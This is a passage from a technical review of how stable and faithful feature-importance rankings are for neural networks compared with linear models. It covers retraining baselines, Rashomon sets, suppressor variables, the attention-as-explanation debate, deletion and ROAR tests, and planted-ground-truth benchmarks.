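The sizes of the network's layers also affected the feature rankings. Claborne and colleagues added up to 4,000 meaningless features to the smallest group of molecules, and the ranking of the real features moved further from the original as more were added. Resizing the layers to match the number of inputs made the ranking more stable when the protein branch started with 128 units per layer, but less stable when it started with 512. In the 128-unit case, resizing also made the predictions worse, so the study offers no simple rule for choosing layer sizes.

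Unstable lists could still be useful for prediction. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the networks scored 0.71 or 0.76 on a harder task with four types of sample, depending on how they combined the branches. Random forests trained on only the top 10% of features from these networks scored 0.75 and 0.71. Good predictions therefore didn't show that a list contained the only important molecules, or that another run would pick the same ones. Claborne and colleagues recommend inspecting each feature's ranks over several training runs.

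Agreement also varies between types of network. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) compares similarly accurate models of street scenes using Kendall's W, which measures agreement among many rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement was 0.32 for models that compare pairs of objects and 0.07 for graph neural networks, which process all the objects as a connected network. For the pair-based models, agreement rose to 0.40 on correct predictions.

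### Why a stable ranking may still be wrong

In Liu and Udell's 2020 tests, global feature rankings became more stable as model accuracy rose, and logistic regression coefficients gave the most stable rankings when models predicted well. For each of 25 datasets, they trained models on 200 bootstrap samples, then repeated the process with smaller and smaller samples to make the models less accurate. Because they lowered accuracy only by shrinking the samples, the experiment can't separate the effect of low accuracy from that of small samples.

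Liu and Udell distinguish precision (getting similar rankings each time) from trueness (getting the right ranking). They also use the share of trials that produce the most common top three features as an upper limit on the chance of finding the true top three. If the most common top three appears in 40% of trials, the true top three can't appear in more than 40%. But an answer can appear in every trial and still be wrong, as could happen if a method always ranked features alphabetically.

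The house-price example has the same problem. The linear model ranks the building's age first every time someone retrains it, although floor area has a larger total effect on every version's predictions.

Two stable feature rankings can contradict each other even when the models are almost equally accurate. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue using 1,000 genes, with 100 strengths of L2 penalty on each of 100 splits of the data. Models with strong and weak penalties differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points. Yet the gene HMGCS2 ranked in the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits with strong penalties and in none with weak ones, while CCK ranked in the top 50 in 2 splits with strong penalties and 87 with weak ones. Repeating the analysis with the same penalty would make either gene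 list look reliable.

Averaging doesn't remove this dependence. Bensmail simulated researchers who try a range of penalties, average the resulting explanations and report the top 50 genes. The average list shared 41 of its 50 genes with the closest single model, but which model was closest depended mainly on where the researcher centred the range.

Bensmail also trained deep networks on these data with different random seeds. Most explanations pointed in the same direction, but a minority had reversed signs. These reversals may matter less than they seem to, because the explanations were for the network's raw output for one class, whereas the prediction depends on the difference between the two classes' outputs.

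### The retraining baseline

If a network's ranking changes a lot after retraining, it can't consistently match a linear model's ranking. So overlap between the two rankings is hard to interpret without the retraining baseline, which is the agreement between copies of the same kind of model trained with different seeds or data. The table shows three invented results.

| Linear model with its retrained copies | Network with its retrained copies | Linear model with network | Interpretation |
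|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | The two kinds of model rank features differently |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | The network's own variation could explain the low overlap |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Changing the kind of model adds no visible disagreement |

The freight study is a real example, because its smallest network agreed with its own retrained copies slightly less than different models agreed with each other on average.

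A linear model's agreement with a network can exceed the baseline agreement between two training runs of that network. Suppose the network's top feature is A in 60% of runs, B in 20% and C in 20%. Two runs then have the same top feature with a probability of 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44. A linear model that always ranks A first matches the network's top feature in 60% of runs, compared with 44% agreement between runs.

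Changing only the random seed makes the linear model look too stable. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has a single best solution for a given dataset and penalty, so retraining it produces the same model apart from small numerical errors. Resampling the training data for both models gives a fairer baseline.

The linear model and the network should then be trained on different samples, as the retrained copies were. Two models trained on the same sample can pick up the same accidental patterns, which would raise their overlap relative to the baseline. All the explanations should also cover the same cases.

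Dividing the overlap by the baseline can be misleading. Bensmail rebuilt a published method for finding biomarkers and refitted it on 20 resamples of its data. The closest refit contained only 23 of the 50 genes the method would report, but this was 2.6 times the average agreement between refits. In the logistic regression experiment, the closest model contained 41 of the 50, only 1.05 times the baseline. The ratio was higher in the less reliable case because the refits agreed so little. Reporting the overlap and the baseline separately avoids this.

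Part of the variation between retrained networks may also come from the explanation method. Hwang and colleagues separated the two sources by changing the training seed and the SHAP seed independently. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on smaller datasets, while rerunning SHAP caused more on larger ones. The disagreement persisted even for high-confidence predictions.

### Is a network's ranking statistically settled?

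For a single trained network, a statistical test can show whether an explanation method used enough samples to settle the order. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker use the fact that many importance scores are averages over random samples, so their errors are approximately normal. If the runner-up is the hardest feature to rule out, the test of first place at the 5% level requires

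(score₁ − score₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²) > 1.96

where SE is the standard error of each score. Suppose the top scores are 0.50 and 0.40, each with a standard error of 0.04. The ratio is 1.77, so first place isn't settled. Doubling the number of samples would reduce the standard errors to about 0.028 and, if the scores stayed the same, raise the ratio to 2.5.

The full procedure tests whether the first-ranked feature really ranks above every lower one, then repeats the test for the second-ranked feature, and so on until a test fails. Another version suits overlap at k because it ignores order within the top k features and tests whether each of them really ranks above every feature outside the top k.

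Goldwasser and Hooker tried both versions on neural networks for five datasets, repeating the SHAP calculation 50 times for each of 30 cases. The error rate never exceeded the chosen level. On a dataset of German loan applicants with 20 features, the test at the 5% level typically confirmed only which feature ranked first, and for more than a quarter of the applicants it didn't confirm even that.

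A significant result means that more SHAP samples from the same network would probably not change the order, but retraining the network still could. Researchers could adapt the test by treating each retrained network's global importance scores as one sample, provided that they allow for correlations between features' scores. The result would then describe the average ranking over training runs, not the ranking of one network.

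### Orderings that all good models share

Another approach is to report only what every near-optimal model agrees on. Laberge and colleagues illustrate it with five networks trained on simulated data with four features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75. The true formula treated these two features symmetrically, and they had equal values in the case being explained, so neither should have ranked higher. Four networks ranked the second feature above the first, but the other network, which had the second-lowest error, ranked the first above the second. Averaging the SHAP values or the ranks hides this disagreement and puts the second feature first.

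Laberge and colleagues leave the two features unordered. They rank both above the third, because all five networks do, and drop the fourth because its sign differs between networks. The result is a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs of features have no stated order.

One analysis of real house prices compared feature rankings across every model of one type whose prediction error was within about $200 of the best model's. For the third most expensive house, all the models ranked overall quality first. Features describing the garage, the first floor and the absence of a second floor also mattered, but the models disagreed about their order.

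The rule is strict because it drops an ordering if even one model in 1,000 contradicts it. A majority rule would keep more orderings but can produce cycles, with A above B, B above C and C above A. A larger tolerance admits more models, which leaves fewer orderings that they all share.

The exact method covers additive regression (which includes linear regression), kernel ridge regression and random forests. For neural networks, Laberge and colleagues suggest training a few that are as diverse as possible. If ten networks give the same ordering of features, that is useful evidence, but another equally accurate network could still give a different one.

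For small decision trees, a limited sample of models can be enough to approximate the feature ranking from a much larger set. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares rankings based on the single best tree, the best 100 and the best 10,000. On a banking dataset, the ranking from 10,000 trees had a Kendall correlation of −0.22 with the single tree's ranking and 0.64 with the ranking from 100 trees. The Jaccard similarity to the top five features from 10,000 trees was 0.4 for the single tree and 1.0 for 100 trees. Networks can differ in far more ways than these trees, so they may need larger samples.

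When equally accurate models rank features in the same order, it is also harder to pick a model for the explanation it gives, a practice known as x-hacking. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, measured the opportunity for this in AutoGluon and H2O, two packages that train many models automatically. For each of 28 datasets, they took the feature that ranked in the top k in the most near-optimal models, and calculated the share of near-optimal models that did not have it in their top k. With a small tolerance for what counted as near-optimal, this share was close to 0 for most datasets in AutoGluon and markedly higher in H2O.

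A score of 0 means only that all the models share at least one top-k feature, so the rest of their lists could still differ. Part of the gap between the packages may also come from Woźnica and colleagues measuring importance from network weights for H2O's deep learning models and by scrambling features for the others.

Researchers can apply the same rule to retrained copies of a linear model and a network. In the house-price example, suppose some networks use the square-metre column and others use the square-foot column. If the columns stay separate, the only ordering all the models share is age above distance from the station. If the columns are grouped, all the models rank area first, age second and distance third.

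## What do high and low agreement show about faithfulness?

The overlap between an explanation's feature ranking and a linear model's coefficients does not by itself show whether the explanation is faithful to the deep network. The coefficients are exactly faithful to the linear model, but they are not derived from the network, so the comparison never checks the explanation against the network itself. Training both models on the same data may be a reason to expect similar rankings, but it does not make the coefficients a standard for faithfulness to the network.

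### Low agreement with a faithful explanation

Suppose that four inputs, x₁ to x₄, are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and that the outcome is

y = x₁ + 3x₃x₄

The input x₂ has no effect. Knowing x₃ alone doesn't help predict y, because x₄ is equally likely to make the product positive or negative. Linear regression therefore gives x₁ a coefficient of 1 and the other inputs coefficients of 0. It explains only 10% of the variance in y, because the product accounts for the other 90%.

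Now suppose a network learns the function exactly. The product adds nothing to the expected output until both x₃ and x₄ are known, so for each order of the inputs, SHAP assigns all of it to whichever of the two comes second. Averaging over the orders gives each input half.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression coefficient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value for the network | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

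Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same values as SHAP. The linear model's only non-zero feature ranks third for the network, so the overlap at k = 1 is 0, even though the explanation is correct. The large gap in accuracy here is a useful sign that the models' rankings may differ, but similar accuracy wouldn't guarantee similar rankings, as the two copies of floor area in the house-price example showed.

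### High agreement with an unfaithful explanation

An explanation method could rank features by their correlation with the outcome without ever running the network. In the example, the correlation is 0.32 for x₁ and 0 for the others, so this ranking matches the linear model's perfectly. The method would give the same ranking for any network, including one with random weights.

When inputs are standardised and uncorrelated, each coefficient in an unpenalised linear regression equals the input's correlation with the outcome multiplied by the outcome's standard deviation. Because that standard deviation is the same for every input, ranking the inputs by coefficient must give the same order as ranking them by correlation.

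Real explanation methods do run the network, but their results can still depend heavily on the data. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) note that explanations of image classifiers often resemble the output of a simple edge detector, which depends only on the image. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) describe a check that randomises the network's weights step by step to see whether the explanation changes. The correlation ranking would fail this check because it doesn't use the network. An explanation that passes depends on the weights but may still be wrong.

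### A large coefficient on an unrelated feature

A linear model's coefficients describe the model exactly, but they can be misleading about the data. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) made this argument in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, using features now known as suppressor variables. A suppressor has no relationship with the outcome, but it improves predictions by removing noise from another feature.

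Suppose blood pressure depends on both age and a disease, and the disease is unrelated to age. A model can detect the disease more accurately by subtracting the effect of age from blood pressure. In the simplest version, x₁ is the disease signal plus a disturbance, and x₂ is the disturbance alone. Then x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. The coefficients are 1 and −1, so the suppressor, x₂, has as large a coefficient in magnitude as the informative feature, x₁.

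In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for the case where x₂ removes only part of the disturbance. The table applies these formulas to two features whose disturbances have a correlation of 0.8 and variances of 0.8 and 0.5.

| Measure of importance | x₁ (informative) | x₂ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
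| Coefficient | 0.70 | −0.71 |
| Standardised coefficient | 0.94 | −0.50 |
| Increase in squared error with the coefficient set to zero | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Increase in squared error with the feature's values scrambled | 1.91 | 0.51 |

Every measure in the table gives the suppressor, x₂, some importance. But the covariance between a feature and the model's output, which Wilming and colleagues call the pattern, is exactly zero for x₂.

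The suppressor's coefficient correctly describes what the model computes, since changing x₂ while keeping x₁ fixed changes the score, but it is a poor guide to which features are related to the disease. A network trained on the same data would probably subtract the effect of age too, and its SHAP values would then also show age as important. Both rankings would be faithful, but a doctor would be wrong to read them as lists of risk factors.

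*Explainable AI needs formalization* goes further and questions what it means for a model to "use" a feature. Older patients have correspondingly different blood pressure, and its effect on the model's output offsets the effect of age. When the two effects cancel perfectly, the output is statistically independent of age. This is a good reason to be careful with the word "use", but age is still part of the computation, which is what faithfulness is about.

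### The case for judging explanations by agreement

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights should correlate with other measures of importance if they explain a network faithfully. They compared attention with the gradient and with leave-one-out importance, which is occlusion of one word at a time. Most of their results are for a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads text in both directions. For comparison, they also tested a simpler network that processes each word separately before attention combines them.

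The table shows average Kendall correlations for four text classification tasks. Where there is a range, it covers the two classes.

| Task | BiLSTM: attention and gradient | Simpler network: attention and gradient | BiLSTM: attention and leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
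| Hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Business or world news | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |

The comparison with the simpler network makes this more convincing than low agreement alone would. The simpler network doesn't mix information between words before attention combines them, so attention should match the gradient fairly well, and it does. In the BiLSTM, each word's internal representation can carry information from the whole text, so a large attention weight on a word need not mean that the word itself mattered.

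Jain and Wallace acknowledge that unimportant words add noise to Kendall's correlation. But the correlation between gradient and leave-one-out importance was on average more than 0.2 higher than the correlation of either with attention, and noise alone would not explain that difference.

In a second experiment, Jain and Wallace searched for different attention weights that would leave a prediction almost unchanged. For one negative film review, they could shift attention from "waste" to "was" with essentially no effect on the output. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) points out that this experiment detaches the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. The network might never produce the alternative weights, as Jain and Wallace partly concede. This objection doesn't affect the correlations in the table.

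Jain and Wallace also say that gradients and leave-one-out importance are not the ground truth, and that it is subjective how strong the correlation should be.

### The case against

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, tested whether established explanation methods meet the same standard. They compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP, along with attention. DeepLIFT takes the difference between the network's outputs for an input and a reference input, and traces it back through the network.

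They explained the predictions of a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and trained each model three times with different random seeds. Two of the five datasets covered sentiment and three covered pairs of sentences, such as whether one sentence contradicts another. They used 500 test examples from each dataset and calculated Kendall's correlation over all the words or tokens. The averages below leave out comparisons between a method and the version of SHAP built on it.

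| Average Kendall correlation | BiLSTM | DistilBERT | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between explanation methods | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Between attention and the explanation methods | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

For DistilBERT, attention agreed with the explanation methods slightly better than those methods agreed with each other. If low correlation is enough to reject attention, it should count against LIME and integrated gradients as well.

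Agreement can also drop sharply when only the model changes. On short sentiment texts, the correlation between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT, although the two models had similar accuracies (82.6% and 84.2%). A method that looks reliable because it agrees with another on one network may therefore disagree with it on a different network.

Neely and colleagues argue that judging explanations by agreement assumes that there is a single ideal ranking and that better methods come closer to it. They doubt that such a ranking exists, because a list of important words captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, and several lists may do so equally well. People can't easily supply an ideal ranking either. For example, if two words together reveal a contradiction between sentences, it is unclear which word is more important.

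They conclude that researchers should stop using agreement to judge explanations unless they know the true ranking. Agreement can still show how methods differ in practice, and low agreement means that two methods aren't interchangeable.

If there were one true ranking, however, low agreement would be informative. When two methods put a pair of features in opposite orders, one of them must be wrong about that pair. With no ties, this implies that

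τ(A, truth) + τ(B, truth) ≤ 1 + τ(A, B)

If methods A and B have an average correlation of 0.11, they can't both have an average correlation above 0.56 with the true rankings. High agreement doesn't show that either method is faithful, because two identical rankings could both be the exact reverse of the true one.

The inequality doesn't apply to a linear model's coefficients and a network's explanation, because they describe different models, and each model can have its own correct ranking.

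### Is there one true set of important features?

Meng and colleagues took the opposite view in their study of intensive-care patients in the MIMIC-IV database. They used the ArchDetect method to find the 50 of 164 features that were most important to each of five networks for predicting death in hospital, then compared the lists. Every pair of lists had a Jaccard similarity above 0.667, which means that any two shared at least 40 of their 50 features, compared with about 15 expected by chance. Among the four networks that took hourly data as input, every pair had a similarity above 0.786.

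Meng and colleagues say this similarity is necessary for ArchDetect to be correct because "the ground truth set of important features is unique". This might be true of the features that affect survival, but ArchDetect explains networks, and networks can use different features. The blood lactate level was in the top 50 only for the most accurate network, and Meng and colleagues themselves conclude that the weaker networks underestimated various laboratory measurements. If that is right, faithful explanations should list different important features for the weaker networks than for the most accurate one.

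The high similarity may also partly reflect that the version of ArchDetect used here can miss interactions between features. It starts with every feature set to zero, restores each one on its own and records the change in the output. For the function y = x₁ + 3x₃x₄, restoring x₃ alone has no effect because x₄ is still zero. ArchDetect would score the four inputs 1, 0, 0 and 0, matching the linear regression exactly and missing the interaction that dominates the network's output. Networks that had learned different interactions could get similar scores for the same reason.

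### Training networks so that their explanations agree

Another response to disagreement is to change the network. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, added a penalty to the training loss that is larger when two explanation methods disagree. The penalty compares both the ranks and the values of the scores from the gradient and integrated gradients. The team tested it on three datasets with six or seven features each.

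On California housing data, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and integrated gradients rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the penalty did not include, rose from 56% to 79%. Random rankings would agree on 50% of pairs, so the second increase is substantial. The networks lost some accuracy, less than two percentage points in one experiment on electricity data, but still outperformed linear models.

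The researchers also checked whether the explanations had become uninformative. They added random features to the data and counted how often at least one appeared in an explanation's top five. With the new penalty, this fell from 11.8% to 9.1% of cases for LIME on the electricity data, and from 43.1% to less than 1% for SmoothGrad on the bank marketing data. These results are reassuring, but the test is not demanding, because a ranking by correlation with the outcome would also put random features near the bottom.

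Training for agreement made the networks more linear, which would bring different explanation methods closer together. But linearity doesn't fully explain the improved agreement, because networks trained with a stronger penalty on large weights also became more linear, with almost no improvement in agreement.

Agreement is weaker evidence that explanations are faithful when a network has been trained to increase it. The explanations may be accurate for the new network, but they don't show that the explanations of the original network were right, because the original may have relied on interactions that the new one has lost. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that greater agreement doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable. Its practical benefit is that the choice of explanation method matters less.

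### When agreement is evidence

Agreement is good evidence of faithfulness when the other ranking is known to be correct for the explained model. Explaining a linear model is therefore a useful check, provided that the known ranking measures the same quantity as the explanation method. It was unclear whether this was true in the tests by Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues.

Agreement with a linear model can also be evidence that an explanation is faithful when the network is nearly linear on the data. Researchers can test for near-linearity by fitting a linear model to the network's outputs and calculating R², the share of the variation in those outputs that the linear model reproduces. If R² is close to 1 and the features are roughly uncorrelated, the fitted model's coefficients should be a good guide to the network's most important features.

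A high R² is less useful further down the list. Suppose that a network computes

x₁ + 0.1x₂ + ⅓x₃x₄

with the same kind of inputs as before. The linear fit has an R² of 0.90 and coefficients of 1, 0.1, 0 and 0. The network's mean absolute SHAP values are 1, 0.1, 0.17 and 0.17. Both rankings put x₁ first, but the linear fit puts x₂ second and SHAP puts it last. The missing 10% of the variation is small compared with the effect of x₁ and large compared with that of x₂.

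Correlated features are a separate problem. In the house-price example, a linear model could match the network's outputs perfectly but divide the weight between the two floor-area columns differently than the network does.

### Deleting features

Deletion tests, like the one in the freight study, involve the network directly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common versions. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when the top features are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only the top features are kept.

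In the first example, removing one feature is enough to show that the correlation ranking is unfaithful to the network. The last column gives the results for a new network trained without that feature.

| Ranking | Top feature | Mean change in output when replaced by its average | Variance in y explained after retraining without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the outcome | x₁ | 1 | 90% |
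| SHAP on the network | x₃ (tied with x₄) | 3 | 10% |

Deletion tests can understate the importance of features that can substitute for each other. If either of two words is enough for a prediction, deleting one may not change the prediction even though both matter.

Han and colleagues found that the results also depend on whether the test sets features to zero or adds noise to them. Picard and colleagues proved that this holds even for a linear model. For example, suppose two inputs have coefficients of 1 and 3 and values of 10 and 2. Setting each to zero changes the score by 10 and 6, which favours methods that rank by coefficient times value. Adding noise that averages 0.5 to each changes the score by 0.5 and 1.5 on average, which favours methods that rank by coefficient.

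Picard and colleagues found the same problem in a large image classifier. They tested more than 15 explanation methods on over 2,000 images, and the order of the methods changed considerably depending on which replacement was used.

Replacements that remove information well also tend to produce images unlike anything in the training data, so the network's output on them may be a poor guide to how it handles normal images. Insertion tests, which start with a blank or noisy image and add the top-ranked pixels first, ranked the methods more consistently. But 80% of the insertion score came from highly unnatural images, so this consistency is weak evidence that the tests are reliable. Picard and colleagues propose designing, for each network, a replacement that produces almost no activity in the network's second-to-last layer. This improved the trade-off between removing information and keeping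 images natural.

These problems add to the one in the freight study, where beating random deletion didn't show that SHAP had found the most important features.

A weaker test checks whether the importance scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that some methods pass automatically, as SHAP and integrated gradients do when calculated exactly. The test also can't detect when a method credits the wrong feature, since swapping two features' scores leaves the sum unchanged.

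### Removing features and retraining

A prediction may change after a deletion because the feature mattered or because the altered input looks strange to the network. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) to separate the two:

1. Explain every case in the training and test data.
2. Replace a fixed share of each case's top-ranked features with an uninformative value.
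3. Train a new network on the altered training data.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test data, and repeat for larger shares.

In ROAR, a faster drop in accuracy indicates a better explanation. In a test on artificial data, accuracy after retraining didn't fall until ROAR had removed 75% of the features and began removing informative ones.

However, the new network differs from the one the explanation described. Suppose the house-price network uses only the square-metre column. A faithful explanation puts that column first, but a new network trained without it can use the square-foot column and predict just as well. ROAR would then suggest that the explanation was poor. The ROAR paper notes that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is removed.

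ROAR can also give better scores to explanations that contain less information about the network. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred the importance maps for image classifiers without using the networks or the images. Blurring a map this way can't add information about the network, yet ROAR scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons with one kind of blurring and 74 of 81 with another. ROAD, a newer test designed to avoid some of ROAR's problems, gave the blurred maps better scores in 78 comparisons with the first kind and 76 with the second.

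The reason seems to be that blurred maps remove connected areas, which destroys more of the visible object than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, a retrained network was 71% accurate after half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28% accurate after one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither method of removal used information about the original network.

Song and colleagues also give an example with two inputs, in which the label always equals the first. A rule that always removes the first input gets a perfect ROAR score for any network, even one that relies on the second. The correlation ranking would pass ROAR here, although it fails in the interaction example.

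These weaknesses matter for the intensive-care study because Meng and colleagues used ROAR to choose ArchDetect. They measured the area under the curve of prediction quality as they removed more features, so a smaller area is better.

| Method | Transformer network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | 0.379 | 0.446 |
| Deleting one feature at a time | 0.425 | 0.479 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.588 | 0.593 |
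| Random order | 0.662 | 0.605 |

ArchDetect clearly found useful information. But each patient had 3,936 values (24 hourly values for each of 164 features), and many were repeats because the researchers filled gaps with earlier or later measurements. If a method selected all 24 values of a feature, removing them would remove that feature's information completely, but if it selected scattered hours, copies would remain. This could explain part of integrated gradients' poor score, just as connected areas did for images.

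### Planting the right answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by creating data in which they decide which features matter. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses datasets of 5,000 cases, each with 20 features and belonging to one of three classes. Only five of the features affect the class. In the linear task, a feature's true importance is the absolute value of its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, divided by the total for all five features. A network trained on these data was 92.1% accurate.

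The planted weights describe how the researchers generated the labels, but the network may have learned a different rule. Each label depends only on which of the three classes has the highest score. Adding the same function of the inputs to all three scores would change how much each feature contributes to a score without changing any label, so even a perfectly accurate network may not have the planted weights.

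Planting an answer also requires a definition of importance. *AGOP-IxG* defines it in its nonlinear tasks as the slope of the true function multiplied by the input's value. For one of these functions, sin(*a*) + *b*², the importance of *a* is 0.43 and that of *b* is 1.28 when *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.8. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and SHAP both give 0.93 for *a* and 0.64 for *b*. This reverses the order, so a correctly calculated explanation would count as wrong even if the network had learned the function perfectly.

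*XAI-Units* (2025) addresses the gap between the data and the network by using hand-built networks with known behaviour and perfect accuracy. These networks are useful for finding errors in an explanation method, but they may lack the redundant and partly learned rules of trained networks. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) instead calculates each feature's true importance by changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's output. The resulting values are based on the model's own behaviour, but they favour explanation methods that make the same kind of change.

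Whether a suppressor should count as important depends on the definition of importance. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tests explanations on data containing suppressors, and Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) likewise treats importance given to a suppressor as a false positive. Under the definition in *AGOP-IxG*'s linear task, the same suppressor would deserve a high score because its weight is large. An explanation could therefore pass one benchmark and fail the other without being wrong about the model.

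Haufe and colleagues recommend planted data but consider them only a partial test, because no set of artificial examples covers everything that occurs in real data. Planted data are most useful for showing that a method fails.

### Fitting a linear model to the network's outputs

The usual comparison uses a linear model trained on the labels. A linear surrogate is instead trained on the network's outputs to imitate the network, so its coefficients are a more relevant standard for the network's explanation. Its R² measures how well it fits those outputs, and therefore how far its coefficients can be relied on. In the first example, the surrogate has the same coefficients as the model trained on the labels (1, 0, 0 and 0), but its R² is only 0.10, so these coefficients miss most of what the network computes.

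*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) calls this R² the linearity score. In tests on artificial and real data, surrogates often reproduced a network's outputs closely but did not match the improvement in accuracy that made the network worth using. Suppose linear effects account for 85% of the variance in an outcome, nonlinear effects for 5% and noise for 10%. A perfect network explains 90% of the variance. The surrogate captures the linear effects, which make up 85/90 of the variation in the network's outputs, so its R² is 0.94. Yet it predicts the outcome no better than an ordinary linear model, and its coefficients don't describe the nonlinear effects.

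Eshbaugh found several cases in which surrogates with a high R² predicted the outcome worse than linear models trained on the labels. These surrogates can still describe the network well, because a good imitation also copies the network's mistakes. The two kinds of linear model can therefore have different coefficients, and when they do, a faithful explanation of the network should agree more closely with the surrogate.
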